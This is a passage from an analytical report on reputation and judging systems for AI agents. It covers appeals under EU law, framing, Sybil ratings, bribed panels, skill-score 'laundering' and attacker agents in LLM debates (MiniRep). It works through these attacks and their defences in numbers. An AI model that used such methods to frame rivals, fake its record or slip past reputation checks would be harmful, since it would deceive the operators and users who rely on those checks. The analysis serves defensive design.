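| Regulation 2019/1150: ranking parameters, reasons, complaints | Businesses selling to consumers | In force; repeal proposed |
| GDPR: explanation of automated decisions | People | In force; changes to access requests proposed |
| AI Act, Article 5: ban on some social scoring | People | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11): notice that a high-risk system is in use | People | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
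| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | People | Not expressly postponed; practical effect uncertain |

### What each remedy does for a framed agent

The computing-time trader from the earlier example refused a partner that had privately cheated it. The judge follows Simple Standing and missed the broken promise, so it gave the trader a bad label. If the label lasts ten rounds and deprives the trader of help worth 5 in each, the trader loses 50 in total.

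*Notice* means that before the trader acts, it knows the norm and what evidence the judge accepts. It can then insist, before the deal, on a signed promise that the judge could check later. Notice helps less if the trader learns the norm only after its partner has cheated it. The trader then knows that it will lose 50 by refusing and 1 by helping, so it helps the attacker.

When the judge gives *reasons*, the trader learns that it was condemned for refusing a recipient in good standing. It now knows that the judge missed the broken promise, but the trader's label is still bad.

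An *appeal* can restore the label. But if the trader isn't given reasons, it might send proof of its past generosity, which is irrelevant to whether this refusal was justified.

| What the trader has | Can it avoid the trap? | Does it know what to dispute? | Can it recover its label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Yes, by demanding a signed promise | Partly | No |
| Reasons only | No | Yes | No |
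| Appeal only | No | No | Only by luck |
| Reasons and appeal | No | Yes | Only if it happens to have proof |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it obtained a signed promise |

Even a successful appeal prevents only part of the loss. If the appeal takes four rounds and the bad label stays in place meanwhile, the trader loses 20 of the 50 before it succeeds. If the label depended only on the latest act, the trader could regain a good label by helping somebody in the next round, and the appeal would come too late to matter. Appeals are most useful when a bad verdict stays on the record for a long time.

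If the judge followed Image Score, proof of the broken promise wouldn't help, and the trader could win only if the reviewer had the power to question the norm itself.

Defectors can appeal too. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 agents bad, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 appeal. If reviewers overturn 80 percent of the wrong labels and 5 percent of the correct ones, they clear 80 honest agents and 45 defectors. More than a third of the successful appeals would come from defectors, but the total number of wrong labels would still fall from 100 to 65.

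### Agents, operators and owners

The European provisions protect people and businesses, not AI agents themselves. A company whose agent sells to consumers on a platform may have rights under Regulation 2019/1150, but the regulation excludes markets where businesses deal only with each other. Göhsl points out that AI agents fit its definitions badly in other ways. For example, a platform has a contract with the businesses that sell on it, but an AI shopping agent can buy from a retailer's website without its provider having a contract with the retailer. The GDPR helps an agent's owner only if the agent's record counts as personal data about an identifiable person, as it might if the owner works alone.

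The argument from unequal access carries over easily, because it concerns competition between operators. A small firm loses business when a larger one learns the norm first, whether or not their agents have interests of their own. The argument about disputing verdicts also carries over, because the operator loses income when its agent gets an undeserved label, and the operator can collect evidence and appeal.

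An agent can use a published norm to choose what to do, but, like Yang and colleagues' merchants, it might not act on a norm just because its prompt states it. Publishing the norm may therefore do more good by letting operators change how their agents work. But operators are too slow to help with decisions an agent must make in seconds, so the agent also needs the norm in a form it can use.

Fuller also argues that governing people by rules commits one to seeing them as responsible agents who can understand rules and answer for breaking them, and that judging them by unpublished rules is an affront to their dignity. He was writing about human beings, and the argument is harder to apply to AI agents. It would cover an AI agent in its own right only if the agent were responsible in this sense, and Hu and colleagues doubt that language-model agents even persist or respond to penalties in the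 way reputation requires. The practical arguments don't depend on settling this, since there is usually a person or firm behind the agent.

Sometimes nobody knows who operates an agent. A judge could give reasons to whoever controls the agent's account, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could then collect 1,000 explanations and use them to work out the norm. Limiting detailed reasons and appeals to operators who identify themselves would make this harder, but would leave honest anonymous operators with no way to contest a false label.

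## How protection against one attack weakens another

A rule that makes one attack harder can make another easier, or harm the honest agents it should protect. Allowing appeals only from operators who identify themselves is one of many defences with such side effects.

### Penalties for unproved accusations

A judge can deter false accusations by penalising agents who make accusations they can't prove, but honest witnesses often lack proof too. Suppose a false accusation is worth 5 to a rival because it scares off the target's customers before the judge rules, and the rival's forged evidence convinces the judge one time in ten. A penalty of *F* deters the rival if 0.9*F* > 5, so *F* must be above about 5.6. An honest witness who gains 1 by reporting a cheat and can prove its case 60 percent of the time reports only if 0.4*F* < 1, or *F* < 2.5, so any penalty large enough to deter the rival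 also silences the witness.

If witnesses know beforehand whether they have proof, those with proof will report no matter how large the penalty is, and those without it will keep quiet. The judge then loses 40 percent of true reports, and a cheat can protect itself by picking customers who keep no receipts.

The judge could also give a reward *R* for each proven accusation. With *F* = 7, the witness reports if 1 + 0.6*R* > 2.8, and the rival stays quiet if 5 + 0.1*R* < 6.3, so any reward between 3 and 13 achieves both. But a provocateur can also collect the reward by drawing an honest agent into a real refusal, which it can easily prove, and then reporting it.

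### Charging for identities

A fee for each new identity makes Sybil attacks more expensive but keeps out honest newcomers who expect to earn little. On the Base blockchain, for example, 20 fake ratings would cost $20 instead of about five cents if each identity cost $1 and could rate an agent only once. The $1 fee would also exceed the $0.70 that the median agent had received in Xiong and colleagues' payment data.

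A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if somebody successfully disputes their rating. But a wealthy seller could then dispute every bad review, and a customer who has lost one cent has little reason to risk a dollar by complaining.

They also suggest weighting ratings by how much the reviewer has paid. If the weight were directly proportional to the amount, a customer who spends $100 would count as much as 10,000 who spend a cent each. This would make fake reviews expensive, but a seller could cheat all its small customers and keep a good score by treating one large customer well.

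### Excuses that defectors can copy

A judge that considers what led up to a refusal can excuse a provoked agent, but a defector can invent a provocation. Suppose 100 agents refuse to help recipients who seem to be in good standing, 30 because the recipient had cheated them and 70 because they never help. A judge that ignores context condemns all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. A judge that hears explanations might accept 24 of the 30 true ones and 14 of the 70 false ones, for a total of 20 mistakes. If defectors learn to tell better stories and the judge accepts 35 false ones, it makes 41 mistakes, more than the 30 it would make by ignoring context.

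A defector can also lie about its opinions. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) discusses observers who judge a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient. Such observers would excuse the computing-time trader in the earlier example, because it had good reason to think badly of the partner that cheated it. But a donor who doesn't want to help could claim to think badly of everyone it meets.

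Their alternative is a public institution, a panel of observers that publishes one agreed reputation for each agent. Only the published reputation counts, so a donor gains nothing by inventing a low opinion of somebody, but a sincere low opinion doesn't count either. When almost everyone follows the institution, an agent that relies on its own experience, such as the trader, will sometimes refuse a recipient the institution considers good, and others will then refuse to help that agent. In the model, private opinions differ because observers see different acts and make random errors, so ignoring them does little harm. It would do more harm if attackers were deliberately cheating agents where the institution couldn't see.

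### Records that last

A long-lasting bad label deters cheating but also increases the damage from framing. Suppose a bad label lowers an agent's earnings by 5 per round for *T* rounds, and an agent can steal 40 with a 50 percent risk that the judge finds out. The expected loss, 0.5 × 5*T*, exceeds 40 only if the label lasts more than 16 rounds. An honest agent that is framed and gets the same label then loses more than 80.

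Longer-lasting labels also make framing more profitable. If a rival spends 10 to frame a competitor and gains 1 for each round the competitor has a bad label, framing is profitable when *T* is above 10. Any label that lasts long enough to deter the theft therefore also makes framing profitable.

Whitewashing, or starting again under a new name, limits how much both thieves and victims can lose. If an agent gives up 20 by whitewashing, neither can lose more than 20. To deter the thief, the judge has to raise that amount above 80, which also raises the most the victim can lose.

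The judge could keep the evidence permanently but agree to reconsider the label. This helps victims who find new proof later, but it also lets thieves keep appealing. If each appeal has an independent 5 percent chance of clearing a guilty agent, an agent that appeals 14 times has a better than even chance of being cleared.

### Choosing a panel's threshold

A panel has to decide how many of its members must approve of an agent before it gets a good label. Radzvilavicius and colleagues express this threshold as a share of the members, but a simple count, *q* out of *Q*, is easier to work with. If each member independently considers an agent good with probability *g*, the agent gets a good label with probability

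Σ (from *k* = *q* to *Q*) C(*Q*, *k*) *g*ᵏ(1 − *g*)^(*Q* − *k*),

where C(*Q*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *Q*. Suppose there are five members and an attacker misleads each one with probability 0.2. Then *g* is 0.2 for a bad agent trying to pass and 0.8 for a good agent that somebody is trying to frame.

| Votes needed for a good label | Bad agent passes | Good agent framed |
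|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Majority voting protects equally against both attacks, but it doesn't always produce the fewest mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 agents are bad and attackers target all 1,000, about 3 bad agents pass and 55 good ones are framed under a majority rule. If an agent needs only two votes to pass, 13 bad agents pass and 6 good ones are framed. The majority rule is better if passing a bad agent does ten times as much harm as framing a good one.

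The calculation assumes that members err independently. If all five are copies of one model and always err together, either attack succeeds 20 percent of the time at any threshold. The same is true under majority voting if three of the five are copies, because those three decide every case. With two copies and three independent members, the figure is about 10 percent. Using more varied models therefore reduces both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. But different models often apply different norms, so honest agents may find it harder to predict what a varied panel will approve.

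An attacker can also bribe members. It needs *q* bribes to get a bad agent passed and *Q* − *q* + 1 to frame a good one, so the threshold again protects against one at the expense of the other. Radzvilavicius and colleagues imagine that a tax pays for the institution and that members share the proceeds equally. If a member earns *I*, and discovery, with probability *p*, costs it both the bribe and this income, it should refuse a bribe of *B* when

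(1 − *p*)*B* < *pI*.

The paper's condition omits *p* on the right-hand side, which implies that members would turn down small bribes even with no risk of discovery. Doubling the panel without raising the tax halves *I*. The attacker then needs about twice as many bribes at half the price, so a larger panel is no more expensive to corrupt.

The best threshold also depends on the norm. In the simulations, each panel member watched a different, randomly chosen act. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, while tolerant panels did best under Image Score and Shunning, where honest agents get bad marks just for meeting bad recipients. With a suitable threshold, all four norms supported high cooperation, and a panel of two was usually enough.

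The tolerance that Image Score needs also protects cheats. With a two-member panel, an honest agent that refuses a bad recipient in one meeting out of ten has a good label 81 percent of the time if both members have to approve, and 99 percent if one approval is enough. For a cheat that helps in only 60 percent of its meetings, requiring only one approval would raise the figure from 36 to 84 percent. The simulations don't include such a cheat, because their agents help everyone, nobody or only those with a good reputation.

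### Averages that resist extreme ratings

A judge that combines numerical ratings can reduce the influence of liars by replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. Xiong and colleagues recommend either one for ERC-8004. The table shows what share of all ratings an attacker must control, first to move a score to any value when ratings have no limits, then to lower an agent's score from 80 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. It assumes all honest reviewers give the agent 80.

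| Method | To reach any score, unlimited ratings | To go from 80 to 60, limited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A single rating | 25% |
| Trimmed mean (20% off each end) | Just over 20% | 35% |
| Median | About 50% | About 50% |

These methods also discard true complaints. Suppose an agent cheats one customer in five, and its customers give it 0 if it cheated them and 100 otherwise. Its mean is 80, but its median and trimmed mean are both 100. An honest agent that got a fifth of its ratings from liars would have the same ratings, so no method of averaging can tell the two apart, and the judge has to find out which complaints are true.

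The median also loses its resistance when honest opinion is divided. Suppose 55 honest customers rate an agent 90 and 45 rate it 10, perhaps because it treats two groups differently. The median is 90, which hides the experience of almost half the customers. If an attacker adds 11 ratings of 10, about a tenth of the new total, the median falls to 10. The mean falls from 54 to 50, and the trimmed mean from 57 to 49.

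Ratings can split this way even when reviewers agree, if they use different scales. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review", apparently on a mixture of 0–5 and 0–100 scales. The median was 4, and a quarter were 86 or higher. A median is meaningful only if the registry first converts the ratings to one scale.

A more basic protection is to limit how many times each reviewer's ratings count, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But such a limit gives a loyal customer with 1,000 purchases the same influence as someone who bought once, and an attacker can get around it by using more identities.

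### Separate scores for each skill

A single score can also mislead because an agent may be good at one kind of work and poor at another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study separate scores for each skill. Agents often have only a few results for a given skill, so the judge also draws on their results for related skills. With one related skill, the score is

(*n*₁*s*₁ + β*n*₂*s*₂) / (*n*₁ + β*n*₂),

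where *n*₁ and *s*₁ are the number of tasks and the average result for the skill in question, *n*₂ and *s*₂ are the same for the related skill, and β sets how much the related results count. For example, with β = 0.1, an agent that averages 75 percent on 4 phone tasks and 90 percent on 20 note-taking tasks gets a phone score of 80 percent.

In their simulations, this works best when agents differ a lot, results are scarce and skills are correlated. With very different agents and one result per skill, the chosen agent was on average 0.107 worse than the best available on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.176 when each skill's score used only its own results. One overall score is enough when agents are much alike, and there is no need to borrow from related skills when results are plentiful.

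The evidence from real agents is weaker. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 language-model agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for things like payments and music. The best single agent succeeded in 48.8 percent of tasks, while picking the best agent for each app would have succeeded in 54.2 percent. But Xia and Wang picked and measured the agents on the same tasks, so the comparison could hardly have favoured the single agent, and some of the gain may be luck. They also used a continuous score from 0 to 1, on which the gain was 0.06 to 0.09 in subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per skill, 0.04 with 24, and 0.01 in a harder set with about 48. They attribute these differences mainly to how strongly the skills correlate, but luck would also produce larger gains where there is less data.

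Borrowing results across task types allows an attack the authors call laundering. An agent with no phone tasks has *n*₁ = 0, so β*n*₂ cancels and its phone score equals its note-taking score. One perfect note-taking task therefore gives it a phone score of 100 percent. In the AppWorld data, such an attacker took over the phone tasks, and the shortfall in competence rose from 0 to 0.94. A cheat with a record of failed phone tasks could do the same after taking a new name.

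Reducing β or limiting how many note-taking tasks count doesn't help, because both changes cancel out. Estimating from the data how closely the two skills are related also fails, because they really are related among honest agents. Refusing to borrow results for any agent that hadn't yet attempted the skill did work. The attacker could still get in by failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks, but 64 weren't enough if it failed two or more phone tasks.

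This rule mainly affects honest agents trying a skill for the first time. An agent with an excellent record in one payment app gets no credit for it in another until it has attempted a task there, even though borrowing records across skills was meant to help agents with few results. A judge could give newcomers a few low-stakes tasks, though they might fail some of them.

Xia and Wang consider only results that a program can check. Where the judge relies on customers' ratings instead, separate scores for each skill are also easier to fake. Raising a mean from 80 to 90 takes one fake rating of 100 for every existing rating, so an agent with 140 ratings needs 140 fake ones to raise a single overall score. If its ratings are spread evenly over seven skills, 20 fake ones are enough to raise the score for one skill by the same amount.

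### Reputation in debates between models

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and then submit them to a system that combines them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims that classical results about reputation don't carry over to this setting for two reasons: outsiders see only the combined answer, so there is no record of how much each agent contributed, and attackers can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable, so the outcome doesn't expose them.

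Their system, also called MiniRep, therefore checks each answer before setting the weight of its author's reputation. It measures how far the answers agree, uses a small language model to judge whether each one is likely to be correct, and checks for signs of manipulation. An agent with an excellent record can lose most of its influence on a question if its answer looks suspicious.

The main tests used ten agents, three of them attackers, and 100 tasks of each type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the attacked columns, this is an average over 112 combinations of models, attackers and attack methods.

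| Method | Maths, no attack | Maths, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 |
| EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Beta Reputation | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

These results don't support the general claim. On maths, MiniRep lost almost five points under attack, while Beta Reputation, a classical method from 2002 that weights agents by their share of good past results, lost less than one. MiniRep still scored higher, but its lead was larger without an attack, so much of its advantage comes from picking better answers in general. On programming, MiniRep was barely ahead of EigenTrust. EigenTrust normally combines participants' ratings of each other, which the agents here didn't give, so the test used an adapted version.

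The classical methods also received the small model's quality scores after every task, feedback that Zhang and colleagues say is missing in a debate. With it, a simple record of past results held up fairly well. The main comparison also had no rounds of debate, so it can't show how reputation works when agents persuade or pressure one another.

MiniRep's defence against copied agents can weaken it against attackers that use different models. It limits the combined weight of *m* agents using the same model to 1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1) times that of the heaviest, to keep an attacker from multiplying its influence with copies. Three equally weighted copies together count for 1.11 agents. But seven honest agents that use the same model count for only 1.25, while three attackers using different models count for 3. The attackers would win unless MiniRep's other checks caught them. The limit also relies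 on a correct list of which model each agent uses, so an attacker that could misreport its model would escape it.
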